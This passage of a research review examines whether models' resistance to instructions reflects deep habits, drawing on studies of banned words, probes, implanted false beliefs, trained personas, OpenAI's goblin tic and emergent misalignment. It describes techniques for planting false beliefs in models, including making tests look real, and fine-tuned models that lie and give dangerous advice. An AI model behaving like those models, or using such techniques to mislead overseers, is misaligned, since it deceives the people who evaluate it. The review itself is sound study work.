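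In failures, the ban had made the forbidden word more likely, so the swap lowered the word's probability, by as much as 0.15. The patched failures were not representative, however, because Rana patched equal numbers from each pressure band. Only a fifth of them had a pressure of 0.8 or more, compared with 70 percent of all failures in the study. Bans backfire mostly at low pressure, so the patched sample overrepresents backfires.

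### Bans that backfire and bans that are too weak

Rana sorts the 624 failures by how the ban changed the word's probability. In 27 percent of them, the ban raised it, which Rana calls priming because naming a word can act as a cue for it. The ban also raised the probability in 13 percent of successes, so priming makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In 40 percent of failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent failure. In the remaining 33 percent, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less.

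Only the 40 percent clearly match the first premise, which assumes that the ban works but the habit is too strong for it. Priming has more to do with the wording of the instruction, and it explains why weak pulls can have high resistance. In the lowest pressure band, the ban reduced the word's probability by 0.02 on average in the 942 successes but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. Across both groups, the ban slightly increased the forbidden words' average probability.

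The 33 percent are ambiguous because a ban of ordinary strength barely lowers a probability that starts close to 100 percent. A small drop can mean that the ban did almost nothing, or that it worked normally but the model's tendency to produce the banned output was very strong. Reporting the change in logits would distinguish the two cases.

Other models also show priming. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models "do not mention X", followed this with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and tracked the probability of X. They report that this probability rebounds right after the instruction, most strongly when the intervening text is on a related topic. However, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

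They also switched off attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, one at a time. Typically 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound, and the strongest were in layers 12 to 17. These layers are earlier than the ones Rana identified, but the two findings may be compatible because Rana patched only the position where the answer begins. Middle layers could prepare information at other positions for the last layers to use.

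Neither study separates the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it. Their comparison prompts leave out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, and mentioning a word can make it more likely to recur even when it isn't forbidden. A third prompt that mentions the word without banning it would show whether the ban has any effect beyond the mention. Rana suggests leaving the word out of the instruction, for example by banning all cities instead of "Paris", but did not test this.

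Rana's results come from one small model and one-word answers. Banning the word "Paris" also conflicts with the question, because "Paris" is the correct answer, so a model that gives it anyway may be prioritizing the question. A ban on em dashes creates little such conflict, because a writer can nearly always use a comma or a colon instead. Semantic pressure in this experiment therefore partly reflects what the task calls for, not only a trained habit.

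### A forbidden concept that stays readable

A model can obey a ban perfectly, which gives an override resistance of zero, and still have the forbidden concept in its activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with 17 concepts and 136 short writing tasks. Each task came in five versions. For example, "Describe an arctic environment" was given alone, with a request to include a white bear, with an instruction not to mention a white bear, with a ban on any allusion to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and with a ban on flowers, which are unrelated to the concept.

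They trained probes at each layer to tell text about a concept from similar text without it, then used the probes to score the model's activations from 0 to 1. They excluded answers that used the forbidden word, so the scores under a ban come only from cases where the model obeyed. Averaged over all tokens, the score at layer 1 was 0.16 when nothing mentioned the concept, 0.79 under the ban, and 0.76 when the model had to include the concept. The increase under the ban was very large, at 2.1 standard deviations (Cohen's d). At the last token alone, the largest increase was from 0.39 to 0.67, or 0.7 standard deviations, and the effect faded in deeper layers.

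A probe could detect the words "white bear" in the ban itself, whatever the model does with the instruction. Some of the study's figures support this. At layer 0, the start of the network, the score at the tokens associated with the concept was 0.80 both when the concept was banned and when it was required, so the probe was apparently responding to the words themselves. An average over all tokens has the same problem, because it includes the tokens of the ban.

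The version with the large white mammal is meant to answer this objection. It never names the concept, but the score rose from 0.14 to 0.67 at the last layer, an increase of 1.7 standard deviations. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, models from two other companies, showed peak increases of about 0.5. The probes were not just detecting a particular word. But the description evokes the concept with or without a ban. A stricter control would use the same description and ask the model to include the animal. If the scores matched, that would show the ban did not contribute to the increase.

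In most of Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparisons, the concept was most readable when the model had to include it, less readable when it was banned, and least readable when nothing mentioned it. They did not find the full white bear effect from human psychology, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more prominent than it would otherwise be.

The paper also reports that forbidden concepts influence the text of obedient answers, but its measurements are poor evidence for this. Under a direct ban, answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to the plain task were, by 0.012 on the paper's similarity scale (0.23 standard deviations). When the ban named an unrelated concept instead, answers were closer by about another 0.012, so telling the model not to mention white bears produced text further from white bears than telling it not to mention flowers.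 The small shift seems to come from adding any ban at all.

The probing results mean that when a model obeys an instruction to avoid something, the concept may still be present in its network. But detecting the concept with a probe does not by itself show how deeply the behavior is internalized. After the instruction "do not use em dashes", a probe would probably detect em dashes even in the Llama models that never write them.

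A probe may also read information that has little effect on behavior. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory rules in the system and user messages and trained probes to predict which rule it would follow. The most accurate kind of probe was right 97 percent of the time. Yet adding its direction to the activations raised obedience to the system message only from 13 to 16 percent, while a direction averaged from several other probes raised it to 53 percent.

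### Other reasons a ban can fail

A ban may fail because its wording doesn't cover the whole habit. When Freeburg banned only markdown, GPT-4.1's essays contained more em dashes than when the ban also named em dashes. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a companion chatbot whose instructions forbade poetic language and listed specific words to avoid. The listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer, per character, than in text the same model wrote without the ban, but unlisted sensory words remained about twice as common as in the users' own messages.

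The same chatbot's instructions also explicitly banned ellipses, but ellipses still appeared in 13 percent of one type of reply, which a narrow scope cannot explain. To separate scope from habit strength, a researcher can name the habit in the instruction and also count its substitutes. If double hyphens replace the em dashes, the ban was too narrow, but if em dashes remain, scope is not the reason. Freeburg checked the Llama essays for double hyphens and shorter dashes and found none.

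Models also follow instructions less well when they write long texts. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports tests in which models had to write up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet a special requirement. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had to meet it, and no model got more than 40 right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 got fewer right in that task than in the 200-section one.

Distance within a conversation can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a user later asked for French. The model kept to English 62 percent of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two messages, but never when there were eight. Its weights were the same throughout, so the drop cannot reflect a difference in how deeply training had instilled anything. The model also still had access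 to the rule, since it could identify the conflict almost every time when asked directly.

The same study used models' written reasoning to sort failures into three kinds. A model may leave the rule out of its reasoning, misjudge which of two rules takes priority, or reach the right decision and then break the rule anyway. Only the third looks like a habit overriding an instruction the model understood. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke formatting rules in short conversations, it had mostly misjudged priority. In longer ones, it increasingly left the rule out. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what the network computes, but it can at least show that identical failure rates have different causes. For em dashes, a simple control is to repeat the ban halfway through an essay and compare the dash rates before and after. If the rate drops after the reminder, the original ban was losing its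 effect.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction because it has a demanding task to do at the same time. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting rules and then added other work. OpenAI's o4-mini followed 86 percent of the rules with no added work and 67 percent when it also had five arithmetic problems to solve. It followed 93 percent when the prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder. Those prompts also dropped the original writing task, which may explain part of the improvement.

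Mittal's results for bans count against the first premise. Rules against commas or certain words were among the most robust, with compliance at or near 100 percent in most cases, even when the model also had to solve an arithmetic problem. Commas are far more common than em dashes in ordinary prose, so if resistance measured the strength of a habit, a ban on commas should be one of the hardest to obey. However, Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, and the rules come from a public benchmark, IFEval, so developers may have trained their models to follow them. If that explains why models obey the comma ban, then training on a particular ban can nearly eliminate resistance even when the habit is very strong.

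An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, changing only how they were delivered and not their text. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first between 23 and 63 percent of the time. Researchers testing a ban on em dashes should therefore put the same ban in several positions, and in both the system and the user message, before attributing a difference between models to their habits.

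Models also follow some kinds of rules more readily than others, whoever issues them. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of contradictory formatting rules. The rule that should take priority was in the system message, and the conflicting rule was in the user message. The models followed single rules 75 to 91 percent of the time but followed the system message in only 10 to 46 percent of conflicts, on average. Newer models do better. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini scored 84 percent on conflicts between system and user messages, and 95 percent after training on such conflicts.

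To measure the preferences themselves, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user message, in both orders, with nothing to indicate which had priority. They define constraint bias as

$$CB = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers that follow each rule. If a model given both "use em dashes" and "do not use em dashes" followed the first in 30 percent of answers and the second in 60 percent, its bias would be −0.33, a moderate preference for the ban. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more than ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out keywords to including them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that they could predict which of two conflicting rules Llama-3.1-8B would follow 80 percent of the time from the type of rule, the style of the prompts and which message contained which rule, without looking inside the network.

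A preference of this kind is hard to separate from a habit because it may be one. Geng and colleagues suggest that models favor lowercase because most of their training text is in lowercase. Comparing the em dash with a mark that the model uses equally often would be a rough control, and Rana's method allows a closer one. A researcher could find places in ordinary prose where a model gives an em dash a certain probability, and others where it gives a semicolon the same probability, then ban each mark and measure how far its logit falls. A third set of prompts would mention the mark without banning it, to measure priming. If the em dash's logit fell less than the semicolon's, the em dash would be more resistant to the ban, and the strength of the habit could not explain the difference because both marks started at the same probability.

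## Resistance beside generality and internal representation

If the second premise is right, the behaviors that withstand instructions should also be the ones the network represents most firmly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured both resistance and internal representation for the same behaviors, along with how widely the behaviors spread. They studied false facts rather than stylistic habits. But they implanted the facts themselves, so they could vary how they did so and see which measurements changed together, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model's em dashes.

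### Belief depth

Researchers sometimes want a model to accept something false, perhaps to replace dangerous knowledge with a plausible error or to see how the model behaves when it mistakes a staged test for real use. A model that only repeats the false sentence when asked serves neither purpose. Slocum and colleagues therefore define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. By their three criteria, the model should apply the fact in indirectly related tasks (generality), maintain it under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and represent it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. The definition does not cover how well the fact withstands retraining.

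The researchers wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. Nine are egregious, such as the claims that cakes are baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F or that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Five are subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten are false versions of events, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after. Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the world of the cake fact, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

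They used three ways of implanting the facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B:

- For prompting, another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For mechanistic editing, an algorithm called AlphaEdit calculated a targeted change to the weights that links a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to a new answer.
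- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, including textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on them as if they were more pretraining text. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, which made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

### How they tested the facts

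To test how generally the model applied the false cake fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. None of these requests mentioned the false temperature. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fit the false world or the real one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

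The robustness tests start from open-ended questions about a false fact and add pressure. In one, a system message told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that assumed the false fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to question its own knowledge. This made almost no difference. In one transcript about cakes, Qwen wrote that 350°F is common advice and then settled on 450°F.

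Another test checked whether training had created only a reflex, in which a keyword in the question triggers the false answer. The researchers surrounded the question with two to ten unrelated, provocative clauses, which can disrupt shallow fine-tuning. The facts implanted with synthetic documents survived this test too.

To examine the representation, they trained a truth probe, which computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

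where $h$ is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, and training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe learned from 200 true and false statements on unrelated subjects, such as whether a certain name belongs to a company or a plant. They then applied it to pairs of answers about the implanted facts. It counted as a success for the implanted fact if the probe classified "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

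A false fact could pass this test and still differ from genuine knowledge in a way the probe had not learned to detect. An adversarial probe searches for such a difference. To train one, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The implanted true facts are a control. Without them, the probe could succeed by recognizing anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

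### Where the measures agree

Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. With synthetic documents, facts that did well on one of the three criteria mostly did well on the others. The egregious facts did worst in practical tasks, under challenge and on the truth probe, while the more plausible ones did well on all three. This is some support for the second premise.

However, each fact was trained on the same number of documents, 40,000. The facts differed in how much they conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Slocum and colleagues measured this conflict by the probability the model gave to the false answer before this training, which accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their measures. A fact that the model abandons under challenge may therefore have had as much training as one it keeps, but conflict more with what the model already knew.

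The facts that did best are also weak evidence that training can build in a deep belief, because a model needs little training to accept what it would have guessed anyway. These facts were false versions of recent events. The researchers had chosen real events that were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the original model already found the false versions likely.

### Where they come apart

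When Llama was given false facts in its prompt, it used them in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the fact, much as it did after training on documents, and the truth probe classified most of them as true. But it often gave them up when challenged. For example, one false fact was that Kansas voters approved a 2022 amendment on abortion by 52 to 48 percent, when in fact they rejected it. When a system message warned of false training, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, while the model trained on documents repeated the false result and its margin.

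Besides changing the answers, the warning lowered the probe's support for the false facts, and the drop was larger in prompted models than in models trained on documents. The representation that a probe measures therefore depends partly on the current conversation, and a researcher who measured it only without the warning would have rated many of the prompted facts as deeply internalized.

Generality can also vary while direct answers barely change. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different kinds there were, down to paraphrases of a single text. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks.

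The adversarial probe picked out most of the implanted false facts, including subtle ones of the kind that withstood argument in the larger model. The exceptions were facts implanted with synthetic documents: all five about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. This comparison is indirect, because the probe test used a smaller model with 40 implanted facts at once and no ordinary web pages in the training mix. Still, it suggests that an implanted fact can withstand argument without being represented like genuine knowledge.

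Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe's ability to distinguish a fact does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves it. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, since a writer asked to assert something odd tends to present it as a remarkable discovery. When they broke down one adversarial probe into simpler features, some responded to false claims, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal something seemed. The probe may be detecting the tone of the documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which also used the cake fact, shows that such traces are hard to remove. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text made the activations less biased toward the implanted subject, but it also affected how well the model's answers fitted the false fact.

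The model that had learned inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong. The weights were the same in both cases, so the correct law had evidently survived the training, even though the model did not use it to solve problems. A model could likewise remove em dashes when asked to edit a text but use them in its own essays. A single resistance score for such a model would depend mostly on which request the researcher chose.

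Evidence was more effective than argument: belief in the implanted facts fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. Slocum and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving the original model search results that supported the false facts. For most types of fact, it gave up its genuine knowledge about as readily. The fall in belief therefore mostly reflects how much models defer to text in their context, rather than how shallowly the facts were implanted.

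### Believing and pretending

A model might also pass these tests by role-playing a belief it doesn't hold. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish this from real belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that implanting a belief by fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still have to check for the belief with essentially the same methods they would use on any other model.

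Slocum and colleagues partly answered this by telling the original Llama to pretend that the false facts were true. It did so convincingly on direct questions, but its performance dropped sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. It also abandoned many of the false facts when a wrong answer would cause real harm, while models trained on documents kept more of them, at least for the subtle errors and the older events. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes testing with harmful beliefs as a slight improvement but not a complete solution, because a model may sometimes role-play those too.

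A related experiment shows that how training is framed matters. Starting each document with a notice that its contents were false weakened the effect of training only for the egregious facts. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the facts were true, it stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instruction. They attribute this to training having changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. If so, the amount of training on a behavior is a poor guide to its depth, because the same examples can teach the model either a default behavior or a role to play.

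Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact, and then gave it facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without citing the prompt 9 percent of the time, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did so 86 percent of the time.

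The resulting beliefs scored well on generality and representation but less well on resistance. On estimates and indirect questions, the model used new facts nearly as often as models trained on documents about those facts, except for events after its training data ended. To examine the representation, Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens that translates middle-layer activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact. When the trained model processed one, they came up no more often than when it recalled a true fact. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authoritative references against it, the trained model gave up its facts more often than the models trained on each fact separately.

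They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a fact without mentioning its source. Afterwards, the model gave way less often under push-back, though still more often than the models trained on each fact. They warn that the model may have learned only to stop citing the prompt, and that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The same caution applies to ChatGPT's improved obedience to bans on em dashes.

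### Personas that survive an instruction to drop them

A persona resembles a stylistic habit more than a fact does, because it affects the manner of an answer more than its content. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, over-apologetic and malicious ones. They described each persona in about ten first-person sentences. In the first stage, distillation, a larger model answered prompts in character, and the researchers used direct preference optimization to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. In the second stage, introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on these texts.

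They compared the result with a system prompt describing the persona, steering, and distillation alone. Each version answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with one of eight instructions to stop playing the persona, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from each answer. They scored its identifications with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines what share of a persona's answers the classifier finds with how often it is right when it picks that persona.

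Personas from system prompts often disappeared, leaving the usual helpful assistant. Fine-tuned personas held up best on average across the models, and the version trained in both stages did better than the one trained by distillation alone. Similarly, facts learned in training withstood challenge better than facts given in prompts.

Steered personas were much more robust to the instructions than prompted ones in Llama and Gemma, though not in Qwen. A steered model keeps the ordinary assistant's weights, and the persona disappears as soon as the researchers stop adding a direction to the activations. The Llama and Gemma results therefore show that a persona can resist instructions without having been trained into the model, if the addition to the activations is strong enough at every token. However, a judge model found the fully trained version's answers more coherent than the steered version's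 in 78 percent of comparisons for Llama, 82 percent for Gemma and 94 percent for Qwen.

The wording of the eight instructions also complicates the comparison. About half tell the model to be itself, for example "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." If training has made sarcasm a model's default manner, the model obeys this instruction by staying sarcastic. Another instruction tells the model to ignore earlier instructions about style. This cancels a system prompt, but a fine-tuned model has no such instructions to ignore. Others do demand a neutral tone, but the published scores average over all eight, and none of the instructions names the trait. They suit the researchers' purpose of finding out whether training had changed the assistant's default character, but that is a different test from telling a sarcastic model not to be sarcastic.

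Maiya and colleagues also tested the personas without instructing the model to drop them. The original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The persona could fade in this test because the first answer was in the ordinary assistant's style.

| Model | F1 after distillation alone | F1 after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
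| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Introspection clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. It added about 8 million tokens of training text to roughly 6 million from distillation, so the gain could come from the amount of training as well as the kind. A third version trained on 8 million more tokens of distillation data instead would separate the two effects.

Qwen's lower scores may be related to the personality it started with. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that models like Qwen have more rigid built-in personalities, which are harder to edit out. If so, a new persona in Qwen has a stronger competitor, as an egregious fact does in Llama. Resistance to role-play can also change for many personas at once. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in activations associated with the assistant character,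 and pushing models toward the assistant end of it made them more resistant to role-play prompts in general.

A persona that is firm in chat may be weak elsewhere. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* (2026) re-tested ten of the released personas and found that a classifier identified them with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94 in chat, but only 0.29 to 0.55 in emails the same models wrote as agents with software tools. Random guessing would score about 0.09. The classifier was trained only on chat answers, so it may have missed personas that take a different form in email. A gap this large still suggests that robustness in one format is weak evidence of robustness in another.

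### From facts and personas to punctuation

Competition probably matters for em dashes too. Implanted facts were easiest to override when the model had strong contrary knowledge, and an em dash competes with commas and colons. Two models trained equally strongly to use em dashes could therefore differ in resistance because one had learned better alternatives.

The probe tests carry over less well to punctuation. A truth probe works because facts are true or false and genuine knowledge provides a standard for comparison, which punctuation lacks. A probe could easily tell an em dash from a comma, but only because they are different tokens. A firm behavior also doesn't need a large change to the network. Slocum and colleagues could implant facts with the smallest kind of weight update their fine-tuning method allows, provided they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one.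 Looking for a large or widespread change would therefore be a poor way to find a deep habit.

Personas are a better comparison, but each consists of many features. A sarcastic model that loses a favorite phrase is still recognizably sarcastic, so a classifier can detect the persona even after many of its features are gone. An em dash count measures only one feature. Researchers could use Maiya and colleagues' models to connect the two measures by choosing a persona with a distinctive punctuation mark, banning only that mark, and checking whether it is harder to remove in the versions whose persona is harder to remove.

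The largest difference is in the kind of instruction. Slocum and colleagues mostly asked the model to work out what was true. A ban on em dashes is an order to behave differently, and the closest equivalent for a fact is an order to pretend. The original Llama obeyed that order on direct questions, even though it had learned the real facts in pretraining, and Slocum and colleagues use such knowledge as their standard of depth. Measured by override resistance, this knowledge would have looked shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote no em dashes under Freeburg's ban, could likewise have a deep habit that it can suspend on request.

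A test closer to the robustness tests would tell the model that training had given it an unnatural punctuation habit and ask it to write as a careful human editor would, without mentioning em dashes. If the model then removed its em dashes, it would have identified them as the habit. If it kept them, it might have failed to recognize them, even if it could perfectly obey an explicit ban.

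## Whether resistance predicts how far a habit spreads

According to the third premise, a habit that withstands a ban should also spread widely. Testing this requires measuring, in each of several models, the habit's override resistance and how often it appears outside the setting where it was trained. A result from Maiya and colleagues already counts against a close link. The personas they trained into small models held up well in chat when the models were told to drop them, but a classifier had trouble recognizing ten of those personas in emails.

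Most research on how far habits spread has not examined resistance, but it has found a good deal about what makes a habit spread. Those findings help in judging whether resistance could be a sign of spread.

### OpenAI's goblins

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company noticed only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led it to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check.

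The numbers did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when a larger increase led to a second investigation. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt telling the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

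The prompt's call for playful language explains part of this difference, and training explains more. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher.

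This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, because something else in training could have favored goblins in both settings.

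The same relative rise can be a much larger absolute rise under one prompt than under another. Suppose training raised goblin mentions from 1 to 5 percent of answers under the Nerdy prompt. The same fivefold rise under another prompt might be from 0.02 to 0.1 percent. We would expect this pattern if training had raised the logit for "goblin" by a similar amount under every prompt, because adding a fixed amount to a logit multiplies any small probability by about the same factor.

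A ban works the same way in reverse. When a word is this rare, or a dash is one option among many, the share of uses that remains depends almost entirely on the ban, so override resistance is a very poor predictor of how far the habit has spread.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more goblins. Developers then used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made goblins more likely still. The supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further searching identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

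OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used creature words even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a developer instruction to Codex against mentioning creatures, and published a command for users who wanted to remove it. The instruction presumably had some effect, since users would otherwise have little reason to remove it. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the model mentions goblins with the instruction in place, so we don't know how strongly the habit resists instructions, even though its wide spread is well documented.

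### Goblins planted on purpose

Besides the goblin habit, Bhalla and colleagues planted four other traits in their small Llama model, one at a time: cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. They then tried to stop preference training from strengthening each trait. One method was to change the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, computed from the model's activations, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. If the original reward contains a hidden bonus for goblins, subtracting the goblin score cancels it. The other three methods were deleting the relevant tokens from the training signal, steering the model toward the trait during training, and adding a prompt that asked for the trait. All four substantially reduced the traits, but deleting tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits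 like cheerfulness, which can appear anywhere in an answer, than for a goblin habit, which depends on particular words.

These methods show that developers can keep a model from learning a habit during training, but not how well a finished model would obey a user who told it to stop mentioning goblins.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a planted habit spreads from one system prompt to others. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that mention goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then counted goblins under different prompts. They define the narrowness of a habit as

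$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is its rate under the training prompt and $\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average rate under the others. When they trained Qwen under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and 39 percent under others, so the habit spread widely. Another training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. This time the habit stayed mostly where it was, with a narrowness of 61.9 percentage points. Averaged over three training prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8 percent of answers under the training prompt and only 0.4 percent under others.

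This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which goblins spread beyond the Nerdy setting. The difference may be partly because OpenAI measured relative growth, and 0.4 percent could still be many times the original rate. Earlier training also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that goblins appeared in 68 percent of answers under other prompts when they trained the model on goblins with no system prompt before training it under one of the three prompts. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model outputs it reused for training included the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, reusing them could have had a similar effect.

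### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The goblin habit kept the same form as it spread, but training can also produce behavior much broader than anything in the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it. In the original tests, training on insecure code did not cause it either when users had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

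Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A dataset of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced it. But such a model can still refuse directly harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out.

A model could fit the insecure code examples by writing insecure code and changing nothing else, yet it learns to misbehave in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues offer an explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the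 weights fits the examples well, and stable if it still fits them well when those weights are slightly disturbed. To find solutions that avoided the broad misconduct, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

This is the best available argument that firmness and breadth go together. If general solutions are more stable, a behavior that has spread widely should also be harder to dislodge. But this stability is a property of the weights, and an instruction banning the behavior doesn't change them. So the argument supports a link between how widely a behavior spreads and how well it resists retraining, but it provides little evidence about how well the behavior resists instructions. A model could have a very stable tendency to give reckless advice and still stop when a user asks it to be careful.

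Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions in another way. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with various learning schedules, which set the size of the weight changes throughout training. They then looked for runs that fitted the examples at least as well as others but misbehaved less elsewhere, because the model might have learned a narrower solution in those runs. They found no substantial differences of this kind, and the small ones shrank as they tested with more questions. We would expect this if the general solution is the easy one, but they tested only one model and one dataset.

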